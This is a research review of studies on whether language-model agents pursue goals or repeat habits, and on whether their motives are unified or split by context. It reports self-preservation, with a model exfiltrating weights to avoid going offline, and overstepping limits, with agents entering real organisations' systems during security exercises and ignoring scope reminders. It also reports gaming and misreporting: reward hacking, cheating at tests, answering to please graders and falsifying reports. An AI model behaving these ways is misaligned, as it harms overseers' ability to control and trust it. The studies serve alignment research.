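To learn whether a setting changes a model's preference or only how the model expresses it, researchers need to present the same decision in each setting. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, another older open model. Each of their prompts assigns the model a goal that it can preserve only by doing something harmful. In one, the goal is to avoid being taken offline for ten minutes, and the harmful action is to send the company's model weights to an unauthorised outsider.

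In the simplest setting, the model chose between acting and refusing by answering with a single letter, and the researchers read the probability of each letter directly from the network. They also had the model compare goals by importance and harms by severity, in separate questions that never paired a goal with a harm. Together, these ratings predicted more than half of the variation in its choices across 252 conflicts. The model was more likely to choose harm when the goal was important and the harm was mild, as expected if it were weighing the two against each other.

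The researchers then wrote an answer letter into the transcript as though the model had chosen it, and asked for a tool call. The model took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 responses after the letter for harm, and in 71 of 2,520 after the letter for refusal. Having a tool therefore rarely overrode the recorded choice. But this is evidence of consistency more than of an underlying preference, because the model followed whichever letter the researchers inserted.

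They then tested 94 of the conflicts in fuller settings. In two settings, the model read a short story containing all the facts and then either described its next action in words or made a tool call. In three others, it worked over several steps in a simulated mailbox. In the most explicit mailbox version, all the messages were already open and the harmful action was named as the only way to preserve the goal. In the next, the messages were open but the model had to work out how to preserve the goal. In the last, the model also had to find and open the messages itself.

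Safety tests usually report how often a model takes the harmful action. Jaipersaud and Creager split this rate into two parts:

harmful-action rate = share of runs that resolve the conflict × harmful share of those runs.

The model resolves the conflict if it ends the run by either taking the harmful action or refusing it and giving up the goal. If it does something else, such as passing the problem to a person or dealing with another message, the conflict stays unresolved.

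In the most explicit mailbox, the model resolved the conflict in 768 of every 1,000 runs, and it acted harmfully in 59 per cent of those, or about 453. When it had to find the messages itself, it resolved the conflict in only about 158 runs in 1,000 and acted harmfully in about 28 of those. It refused in about 130 runs and neither refused nor acted harmfully in the other 842, so the harmful rate of 2.8 per cent does not mean that it nearly always refused.

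| Setting | Runs that resolve the conflict | Harmful share of those runs | Harmful-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, action in words | 91.7% | 52.1% | 47.8% |
| Story, tool call | 86.9% | 84.9% | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, messages open and harmful action named | 76.8% | 59.0% | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, messages open | 58.5% | 43.4% | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, messages closed | 15.8% | 17.6% | 2.8% |

Asking the model for a tool call instead of a description raised the rate of harmful actions, while making it discover more of the conflict lowered the rate. Adding a story also lowered the rate in a comparison of single-letter answers with and without one. On the researchers' fitted line, a conflict with even odds of refusal without a story had odds of nearly 2,000 to 1 in favour of refusal with one.

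Several of these results suggest that the model has one preference, which shows up differently in different settings. The story made the model more likely to refuse in most conflicts, but the conflicts where it refused least without the story also tended to be those where it refused least with it (the rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 would mean an identical order). The rate in the closed mailbox was very low mainly because the model often never resolved the conflict. It could not take the harmful action there until it had found the necessary account names in the messages, so in many runs it may have lacked an opportunity. Some unresolved runs could also reflect restraint, since a model that noticed the harmful option and did something else without saying so would not count as having refused.

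But the preference was not entirely fixed. In the two story settings, the harmful share rose from 52 to 85 per cent when the model answered with a tool call. Lack of opportunity can't explain the rise, because the model had the same facts and could choose the same actions in both settings. Either the tool format weakened a restraint, or it changed what the model preferred. The harmful share also fell from one mailbox to the next, although the researchers could not rule out that this decline was specific to the goals and harms they had chosen.

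The conflict about being taken offline is even harder to explain by a single preference. The probability of the harmful letter was 84 per cent without a story and below 0.1 per cent with one. When the model could describe its action in words, it chose to send the weights in all ten responses, as it did in all ten tool calls. On average, moving from letters to words raised the harmful rate only from 37.5 to 47.8 per cent, so a uniform shift could not have produced this reversal. The letter question may have prompted a refusal because it bluntly described the action as a transfer of proprietary weights to an unauthorised party. In the other two versions, the model had to connect the action with the restriction itself.

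These experiments also assigned the goal in every setting, so they show how a setting can change what a model does to pursue an assigned goal, but not whether tools can activate a goal that nobody assigned.

### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue

Other experiments provide clearer evidence that a disposition can be inactive, or nearly so, until something in the input triggers it. They build on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in unrelated conversations.

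In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when harmless examples dilute the harmful ones, as they probably would in real training. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish, 20 per cent of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They then asked it questions unrelated to cooking.

The model gave no misaligned answers to the generic questions, but it gave some when the researchers related the same questions to the sea. The rate was 4.3 per cent when they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 1.4 per cent when they asked which historical figures to invite to a seafood dinner, and 8.7 per cent when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. The model also matched the original GPT-4o on a standard truthfulness test that did not mention the sea.

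The effect was larger with insecure code. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations, then told the models to write their answers inside a small Python template. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the training data, 22.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2 per cent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Without the template, GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4 per cent and GPT-4.1's below 2.1 per cent, even when up to 90 per cent of the data was insecure code.

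Further training on harmless conversations did not completely remove the effect. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the template was used, about ten times the rate without it. Ordinary questions would hardly have revealed this small remaining effect.

The cue itself made the difference in these results, since the models had the same opportunity to do harm with or without it. They were only writing text in every case, and they could have given harmful advice about making money on land as easily as at sea. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad examples changes a model both in general and in contexts like those examples, and that harmless examples remove much of the general change but leave some of the change in those contexts.

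The cues did not have to make sense as reasons for misbehaving. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The trained models nearly always gave their name as Hitler when given that instruction, but most of them rarely or never did so without it. Some also gave that name when told never to adopt an unexpected character. A model deliberately hiding a character would have little reason to reveal it in response to that second instruction, so the reaction looks more like a response to familiar words.

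It is harder to tell an inactive disposition from one that training holds back. The harmless recipes may have left the model with no tendency to misbehave on land, or they may have taught it a restraint that works on most questions but fails near the sea. Weakening the model's restraint during generic questions could help distinguish these possibilities, but the experiments did not test this.

A narrow cue can trigger misbehaviour on subjects beyond those in the training examples. A model whose only bad training examples were poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned answers about making money. Models trained partly on insecure code gave misaligned answers on subjects unrelated to code when they answered inside the template. These bad answers to single questions are not evidence of a goal, though, since none of the models had to keep working towards an outcome.

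The cues in these experiments were topics, formats and instructions, not tools or permissions. Dubiński and colleagues mention an earlier Anthropic study closer to the agentic case. Its models had learned reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways the designers did not intend, and had become misaligned more generally. Safety training in conversation removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some agentic tests. Those tests changed both the cues and the opportunities, so they cannot show which of the two mattered.

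Researchers could separate them in the booking case by keeping the opportunity constant. The model would advise the engineer twice, once in an ordinary conversation and once with a list of server tools in its input, all marked as disabled. The list would not give the model any new way to affect the service. If its advice were slanted only when the list was there, the mention of tools would be acting as a cue.

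## Do AI agents pursue outcomes or repeat learned routines?

If a mention of tools activates a disposition in an AI agent, the agent may repeat practised steps, or it may pursue a result and change its steps when they stop working. Several studies from 2026 give evidence on this, although most of the researchers had other purposes, such as making agents more reliable. How much we can learn from each study depends on whether the researchers changed the value of the outcome, the effect of the action, the route to the outcome, or the cues around the agent.

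### Acting without a task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of recorded agent runs and replaced the task description with "xxxx", but kept the earlier actions, the current scene and the available actions. The runs came from three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). The instructions allowed the model to ask a question instead of acting. Five models each gave ten responses to every moment.

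In two of the environments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted in most of its responses and asked for information about the task in the rest. It acted more often when the agent's recent steps suggested a specific next one (for example, the agent had picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe) than when a choice was still open (the agent had only picked up the phone).

| Environment | Acted, all moments | Acted, next step suggested | Acted, choice still open |
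|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 81.3% | 99.7% | 28.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 36.7% | 60.2% | 1.8% |
| WebShop | 94.6% | 100% | 89.2% |

Some of this may be routine, but the models could also have guessed the task from the earlier actions and pursued their guess. On a page selling curtains, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated a goal, reasoned that the earlier choice of grey must reflect what the user wanted, and bought the curtains. This was careless, since it could have asked, but it chose its action by thinking about an outcome. Opening a safe also takes little effort and would serve many different tasks.

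Guessing is a less convincing explanation when a model's output states that it lacks necessary information. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's output noted missing requirements in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions. A second language model, acting as a judge, classified all 920 as depending on goal details that the agent did not have.

Liu and colleagues also ran whole tasks with damaged descriptions and let the agents ask for the missing part. In ALFWorld, they might shorten "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol never asked a question there, but its guesses were usually good enough, and its success rate fell only from 94.7 to 90 per cent. In ScienceWorld, the damage could remove the rule for sorting results into boxes, which no one could guess. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate there fell from 84 to 52 per cent. In 59 of the 62 cases where it succeeded with the full description and failed with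 the damaged one, it had not asked for the missing information.

An agent pursuing the right result for the user had good reason to ask in those cases. But training may have discouraged questions. Anthropic, for example, penalised unnecessary ones when it trained one of its Claude models. These experiments are therefore good evidence that agents can keep working without knowing what the work is for, but they can't show whether an agent would stop pursuing an outcome that had lost its value.

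### Changing the task but not the scene

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) seven smaller open models on recorded runs so that the models learned to reproduce the recorded actions. They then took moments from such recordings and replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. For instance, if the recorded action was to select blue on a product page, the new task might require red. The researchers counted how often the models still took the recorded action.

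Before fine-tuning, the models repeated the unsuitable action in 0 to 10 per cent of responses, depending on the model and environment. After 800 rounds of training, they repeated it in 6.6 to 55 per cent, and the rate had risen in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Ministral-8B's rate on household chores rose the most, from 6 to 55 per cent.

Training Qwen3-8B on examples that began by restating the task did not solve the problem. In one case, the model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

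This test resembles outcome devaluation. The scene and the familiar action stay the same, but the agent no longer has a reason to want the action's result. If it still performs the action, it may be responding to the scene. The increase with training is also similar to what happened with the rats, which stopped responding to devaluation after extended practice.

The test only partly resembles a devaluation experiment with rats, because the rat has to infer that pressing the lever is no longer worthwhile, while the language model only had to follow a new instruction. The prompt also presented the new task as if it had applied from the start, although the earlier steps had served a different task.

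A devaluation test also needs a comparison with the original task, because the rate of unsuitable actions under the new task alone doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed. If a model takes the recorded action in 80 per cent of responses under the original task and 14 per cent under the new one, it is very sensitive to the task. It is much less sensitive if the rate falls from only 20 per cent to 14 per cent.

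The increase with training is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers counted unreadable responses as not repeating the action, so part of the rise could come from models learning to answer in the right format. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since the repetition rate also rose between the 20th and 800th rounds in 20 of the 21 combinations. Even after 800 rounds, the rate was below 20 per cent in 15 of the 21.

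Most of the training used imitation, which rewards a model for reproducing an action regardless of why it does so. After reinforcement learning, one small model also repeated unsuitable actions more often. The researchers then tried a training method that penalised a model for becoming less sensitive to changes in the task. With this method, Qwen3-8B repeated fewer unsuitable actions, and its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent. Training therefore partly determines how much an agent's context controls its actions.

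### Goals that drift

During a long task, an agent's own earlier actions become part of its input and may act as cues. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether such a record can pull an agent away from its goal. They used a stock-trading simulation from a 2025 study by Arike and colleagues, in which an agent must either maximise profit or minimise emissions. The two aims conflict, and the simulation adds news and messages that press the agent to abandon the one it has. Menon and colleagues measured drift as

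drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) / total money.

An agent with all its money in the right stocks scores 0, and one with all its money in the wrong stocks scores 1. With 80 per cent in the right stocks, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

The newer models, from 2025, held to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. The researchers then asked them to continue from the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal when they could reason at length before acting, but had trouble restoring the portfolio. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently restored it.

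The models may have been copying the pattern in the record, or they may have treated their predecessor's choices as evidence of what the firm wanted. Unclear instructions also contributed, as GPT-5-mini restored the portfolio less well when its instructions didn't explicitly require it to use the whole budget, including money already in stocks. In a second simulation, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room, early results suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the environment.

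Another of their experiments is closer to outcome devaluation. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to ask for lower emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasoned at length usually switched. The researchers could not tell whether the models that kept pursuing profit had missed the new instruction or had chosen to follow precedent.

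The available stocks varied from quarter to quarter, so the models that continued had to choose new ones that would make money. They were therefore pursuing an aim rather than repeating a fixed list of trades. Inertia may have determined which goal they had, but they still pursued it flexibly. Similarly, the agent in the key-collecting game followed a rigid order of targets but navigated to them flexibly.

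When the goal changed from low emissions to profit, some models put new money into profitable stocks but, in the same run, kept the low-emission stocks they already held. Unless they misread the instructions, they pursued the current goal in new decisions but did not revisit earlier ones.

### Actions that no longer achieve anything

Agents can also differ in how they respond when an action stops being useful. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, to reach a goal square in grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it picked up the key in only 17 per cent of runs.

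GPT-OSS-20B mostly fetched the key when it was useful. The agent in the key-collecting game had kept going for a useless key, but it had trained on games in which keys mattered. Nobody had trained GPT-OSS-20B to fetch keys in these grids, and the grid it was shown had no door. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can select an action for its effect, but weaker evidence that it would still do so after long practice.

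The useless key still had some influence. When two routes were equally short, the model took the one with the key in about 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. They also report that 75 per cent of its wrong moves in the grids without a door were towards the key, but about half of all random moves in an open grid would bring an agent closer to any given square, which makes that figure less striking.

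The model also found its way through newly generated grids, and rotating or mirroring them made no significant difference. It made more mistakes in large grids, but an inaccurate internal map of the layout could explain many of these. The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct this map from the model's activations. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the reconstruction was rough and most of the researchers' edits to the activations did not change what the model did.

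*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested small search agents, with 7 to 8 billion weights, by replacing their search results with useless ones. The agents recognised that the results were useless but, with one partial exception, kept searching even when they were told when to stop and how many useless results they had received. Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, did not learn to stop either.

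This looks like a habit, but an agent pursuing the answer would also have had little reason to stop early, because searching carried no penalty and using every search before a known deadline did not lower the agents' success. Experiments on people have the same problem when there is no penalty for pressing a key. The researchers also used a separate copy of each conversation to ask whether the results were useful, so the acting agent may not have been considering that question when it chose to search again.

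### A toolkit or a drive

An agent with a strong goal should look for another method when its first one fails. In 2026, two researchers trained the open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on coding tasks designed to allow reward hacking. Earlier experiments had usually offered one to three tricks that worked on every task. The new tasks required a wider variety of tricks, some of which depended on the details of the problem, so a model could not rely on memorising one. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS sometimes wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first.

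Cheating increased mainly on tests that resembled the training tasks or made it fairly obvious how the score worked. The researchers had expected a model with a general drive for reward to cheat more on any test with a score it could manipulate. In a maze task, the model could have searched the computer for the file that calculated its reward. It usually did not, though it cheated successfully the few times it found the file. In unfamiliar settings, the models often stopped after trying the first trick they came up with.

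The researchers concluded that the models had probably learned a set of strategies they could transfer to similar tasks, with only a slight drive to use them. Such a set allows more flexibility than a single habit. On a new task meant to tempt a model into taking extra processors, the model mostly did long calculations in advance instead. But models had also calculated answers in advance during training, so it may have been reusing a strategy it had already learned.

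Stopping after one attempt is weaker evidence against a drive than it first appears. In some cases the first trick worked, and in others the model was wrong about what would earn the reward. A model that wrongly treats its attempt as a success has no reason to try again, even if it has a strong drive for reward. Training also included a slight penalty for length, which may have discouraged exploration. A better test would make the failure obvious and leave another route that is easy to try.

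Partway through training, the researchers also told the models never to cheat. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, and the models did not mention the instruction in the transcripts the researchers read. Training still rewarded cheating, so this was not a devaluation test. But the result suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to disregard an instruction that conflicts with its reward, much as the fine-tuned models came to pay less attention to a changed task.

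The researchers acknowledged that they may have trained the models too briefly or too narrowly to produce a general drive. Nearly all the tasks involved software, and the researchers could try only a limited number of training runs and settings. Kimi was harder to train than GPT-OSS and never discovered how to cheat in one of the environments. Near the end of its run, GPT-OSS began producing random text in a small share of attempts. The researchers discarded that part of the run, but the fault may also have affected earlier stages.

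Their interpretation is the most natural one for these two models, but it is much less certain for models trained for longer on a wider range of tasks. Measurements of whether models try to please their grader address more directly whether it holds for those models.

### Persistence in security tests

Anthropic's assessment describes more persistent agents. Four Claude models had to find hidden information in simulated security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They entered real organisations' systems. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

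In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, most of them in pursuit of a single plan. Obstacles repeatedly blocked the plan, and the model kept trying other ways to carry it out. Many of the obstacles came from real services, so the exercise's designers had not prepared them or their solutions. The model may have practised similar steps in training, but a fixed sequence would hardly have lasted so long.

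The models could also give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command failed. It tried to end the exercise seven more times during the run while continuing to look for the information. An unreleased research model also lost its target. Anthropic replayed that run from the point where the model discovered the loss, adding an instruction that it could quit without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. The model quit within four turns in every replay. It may therefore have been trying to bring the task to an acceptable end, which did not always require finding the information.

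Mythos 5 also discounted evidence that it had left the simulation. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the original run, the model clearly identified evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions.

In replays from one point, stronger evidence that the model's target was real raised the share of responses in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays either way. If the model proceeded because it believed it was in a simulation, growing doubt should have made it proceed less often. It may instead have been finding reasons to continue a task it was already pursuing. But Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so the model may have learned to assume it is in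 one.

A direct statement that a system was live had a much larger effect. Mythos 5 then never continued with its original approach, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The research model behaved similarly when it saw only unambiguous evidence that systems were real. It left those systems alone and always began to look for simulated ones, so both models could change their method while pursuing the same goal.

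Other replays suggest that the models' own recent actions made them more likely to continue. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the last message reminded it to stay within the limits of the exercise, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. A model that had weighed the reminder and adopted it as a limit should still have respected it three turns later.

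The research model stopped by itself in the original run, after it recognised the name of a real company and declared the company out of scope. This was probably luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment for up to ten more actions, the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of cases. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the name with an invented one, and always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. The model was therefore disposed to leave real companies alone, but this disposition rarely made it stop unless its reasoning included the fact that the company was real.

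Authorisation mattered more to Claude Opus 4.7. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, and further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. When a notice on the company's system forbade access, the model's rate of engagement with the system fell from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. We would expect this if the model's goal was to complete the exercise, since an attack outside the exercise would not serve that goal.

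Replays are limited as evidence because they start from a record that already contains many questionable actions, which a model may continue as it would any pattern. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to classify the results. Still, the incidents are better evidence that models pursue outcomes flexibly than the coding experiment is that they don't, because the models in the incidents faced long tasks and unplanned obstacles. Training can also change this behaviour. Anthropic gave one version of Mythos 5 more practice on tasks designed to teach boundaries, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. That version was less inclined to explain away evidence and prohibitions.

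### Routine and pursuit in one agent

A single agent can both repeat routines and pursue outcomes, as rats do. In the invented booking case, an error in the server log might trigger a practised restart command, and the model might begin to plan only when the command fails. Routine could also determine which aim the model adopts. The model might adopt the aim of keeping the service up because its last fifty actions served that aim, then pursue it inventively.

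Blocking the command may be enough to stop a practised response, but it will not stop a model that has adopted an aim through momentum. A reminder just before the model's next action may change that aim. Engineers therefore need to test what controls each part of the behaviour, because judging the agent as a whole could mislead them.

None of these experiments includes a proper outcome devaluation test on an agent that has practised an action. A side study in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) comes closest to changing an outcome's value. Models had to fill nets and could keep filling one or abandon it for another. The researchers estimated how valuable the alternative had to be before a model was equally likely to stay or switch. Qwen3 32B favoured its current goal about as strongly as people did, but completed fewer goals, possibly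 because it chose worse alternatives when it switched. However, the models could see the offers and had not been trained in a routine beforehand, so the study could not show whether practice makes an agent insensitive to value.

The missing experiment would start with identical copies of one model. Some would get brief reinforcement learning on restarting a service, and others much more. Half of each group would then watch another program start the service and discover that every booking it took used up money they needed for their task, so the service would no longer be valuable to them. They would not be able to restart it themselves at this stage. The other half would have the same experience with an unrelated service. Finally, every copy would get the server log and restart command from training, with no new information about bookings.

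Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that if an experimenter describes a change in words, a language model can extrapolate from its training text to how a person would react. They cite an experiment in which people learned to fear a face by receiving shocks, by watching someone else receive them, or by being told to expect them. All three groups reacted when they could see the face clearly, but those who had only been told did not react when it appeared too briefly to notice. This is another reason to let the server agent discover the losses for itself rather than describe them to it.

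The experimenters would also have to decide where to store the lesson. If the record of the losses stays in the model's input, the model can reread it when deciding what to do. If they train the lesson into the weights, that training might directly weaken the restart response. The copies that had the same training with an unrelated service would help to detect this. As before, letting the model choose without effort whether the service is up or down would show whether the devaluation had worked.

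If copies with little practice restarted the service less often after it lost its value, but copies with extensive practice did not, practice had probably turned a goal-directed action into a habit. If both groups restarted it less often, the action had remained goal-directed. The experimenters could then disable the restart command. A copy with extensive practice might choose to leave the service down when asked, restart it anyway when it saw the familiar log, and invent a new method when the command failed. That copy would be pursuing a habitual aim in a flexible way.

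## One motive across contexts or a separate one for each

Suppose the model that keeps restarting the booking service also misbehaves in two other jobs. When it writes code, it deletes tests that it can't pass, and when it summarises research, it overstates the findings. It does none of this in conversation. The model may have learned a separate routine or aim for each job. Or it may have a single aim, which is to get a good score from whatever grades its work. All three kinds of misbehaviour could have raised its score in training.

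If each job has its own motive, retraining the model to leave the tests alone may not improve its summaries, and a job unlike any in training should not bring out misbehaviour. A single motive across jobs would be a standing goal, and the model should look for a way to score well in the new job too. The model would then behave well in conversation either because it believed nothing was grading it there or because good behaviour scored well.

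### One refined character

Language models learn to imitate many characters in pre-training. To continue a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model has to track what each of them knows and wants. A persona is a character that a model can enact, with its own typical beliefs and values. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, and that people who use an AI assistant mainly interact with this character.

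According to the persona selection model, training a model on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. This would explain why training on insecure code leads to emergent misalignment. Someone who hides security flaws in a customer's code is probably malicious, so the Assistant becomes more malicious in general. When researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the broad misalignment did not appear. This is good evidence for the persona selection model, because the code was essentially the same but writing it no longer implied malice.

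A model that is considerate in conversation but cheats at coding is harder to explain if it has a single refined character, because that character should behave in much the same way everywhere. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of AI assistants' behaviour their account explains.

### Split personas

Jan Betley's *RL creates split personas* (2026) modifies the model to cover such cases. Betley, who also worked on the conditional misalignment experiments, suggests that enough reinforcement learning teaches an AI to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in the current context. The post reports no new experiments, and Betley calls the framework far from proven.

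Betley argues that a training task that rewards cheating changes the model in two ways. The model becomes more likely to cheat in general, and more likely to cheat in similar tasks specifically. Training in other environments weakens or cancels the general change but leaves part of the task-specific one.

As an invented example, suppose a model's tendency to cheat is the sum of a general score and a score for the type of task, all starting at zero. Training on a coding task that rewards cheating adds one point to both the general and coding scores. Training on a conversation that rewards honesty subtracts one point from both the general and conversation scores. After 100 of each, the general score is back at zero, the coding score is 100 and the conversation score is −100. The model now cheats more at coding and less in conversation, and its behaviour in unfamiliar tasks has not changed.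 Real updates don't add up so neatly, but alignment training could similarly succeed in conversation without reaching the coding tasks. Betley thinks it possible that no amount of alignment training would be enough if developers also kept training on tasks that reward misbehaviour.

A model's beliefs, like its values, could differ between contexts. Suppose that in some training tasks a model can earn reward by breaking into a system on the real internet, that legitimate ways to earn it are harder, and that training never penalises the break-in. Training would then reward a model that concludes it is in a simulation and carries on, but not one that concludes the system is real and stops. The model could learn to conclude that it is in a simulation during such tasks and still judge correctly when someone simply asks whether a system is real.

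Anthropic's security incidents fit this description. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a harmful software package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. But copies that were only asked about the evidence judged most of it to be real. Betley already knew of these incidents when writing the post, so they support the framework less than a successful prediction would.

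The framework could also explain how a well-behaved model comes to justify bad behaviour. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes produces. A well-behaved model almost never writes that it is about to do something wrong, but it may occasionally write that the user would welcome a shortcut or that nothing in a simulation matters. If those lines precede high-scoring actions, training strengthens them. Betley suggests, with less confidence, that a stronger good persona makes such excuses more common, because bad behaviour is harder to reconcile with it.

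If personas do split in this way, asking a model in conversation whether it would cheat at coding is a poor test, because the answer would come from the conversational persona, which might sincerely predict good behaviour. One commenter on the post reports that models in the middle of cheating answer honestly when asked a simple question such as "are you doing what you should be doing?" This could be a quick change of persona. It could also reflect a single aim of pleasing a grader, since someone asking that question would reward an honest answer.

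Like a shard, a persona has the most influence in situations similar to those that reinforced it. But a persona is a whole character with beliefs as well as values, so it could plan and find ways around obstacles, which would make its aims trigger-bound goals.

### One aim of pleasing the grader

The main rival account is that the model has learned to work out what its grader rewards and then do it. The grader may be a program that runs tests, another language model or a person checking the work. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

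Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A well-known game-playing agent hacked its reward by spinning its boat to earn points, which its designers had not intended, but it had no concept of a reward. A language model that could rig a test but holds back because it expects a grader to notice is seeking reward without hacking. Reward-seekers can therefore look well behaved under supervision and misbehave when they predict that no competent grader is present.

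*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from OpenAI's o3. A user asked a late-training version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

To measure the disposition more systematically, the researchers had to change what a model believed about its grader. Stating a claim about the grader in the prompt might not work, because models may not believe what is in a prompt, so the researchers fine-tuned the model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks that treated the claim as true.

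Instilling one belief would still have left the result unclear. Suppose a model learns that its grader likes list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops in the Python programming language, and starts to write more of them. It may want to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the documents may simply have brought them to mind. The researchers therefore trained two copies. One learned that the grader likes comprehensions while the developer likes loops, and the other learned the reverse. They then calculated

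grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second.

If the first copy used comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, the gap would be 30 percentage points. A model with its own preference for comprehensions would use them equally in both copies, giving a gap of zero, and a model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. The researchers also tested the grader against users and against an invented European regulation, and tested those other authorities against one another.

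They applied this to several checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from an o3 training run that concentrated on capabilities and included no safety training. With three neutral choices of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. The gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

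Honesty changed in a similar way. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then could not finish its task without it. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. They taught the other copy the reverse. The copies differed only slightly in honesty at the early checkpoint but by a large amount at the late one.

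These experiments closely resemble the psychologists' tests of whether an action depends on what it achieves. The two copies in each pair had opposite beliefs about which action would earn approval. A coding habit that didn't depend on approval would have been the same in both, so the difference in their behavior is evidence that the late checkpoint chose its actions partly for the approval it expected.

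### What the grader gap leaves open

The researchers checked their method on models whose dispositions they knew more about. They trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120b to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version had the largest gap in favour of the authority it had been trained to favour. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. The average gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the ordinary GPT-OSS 120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version. The gap changed much less in a reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5.

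The 86-point gap measures whose preference the model follows when doing so takes no extra effort. Writing a comprehension is no harder than writing a loop, and the documents had already specified which one the grader liked. A model could have a large gap and still give up after one attempt when it has to search a computer for the file that sets its score. The gap can therefore be consistent with the earlier coding experiment on the same two base models, which suggested that they had learned a transferable set of tricks with only a slight drive to use them.

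A grader gap also doesn't show why a model seeks approval. The model may value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid retraining and protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues' definition includes both. Similarly, a commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* thinks nobody can yet tell what o3 was seeking late in its capabilities training, though some readers had dismissed the model as merely seeking reward on the current task.

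All the reported tests of o3 involved coding or other assigned work, so the growing gap shows a broad aim within that kind of context. That aim could belong to a persona that appears only there. In a reply to *RL creates split personas*, one of the study's co-authors accepts that reward-seeking has always depended on the setting, both in OpenAI's models and in Anthropic's Claude Fable.

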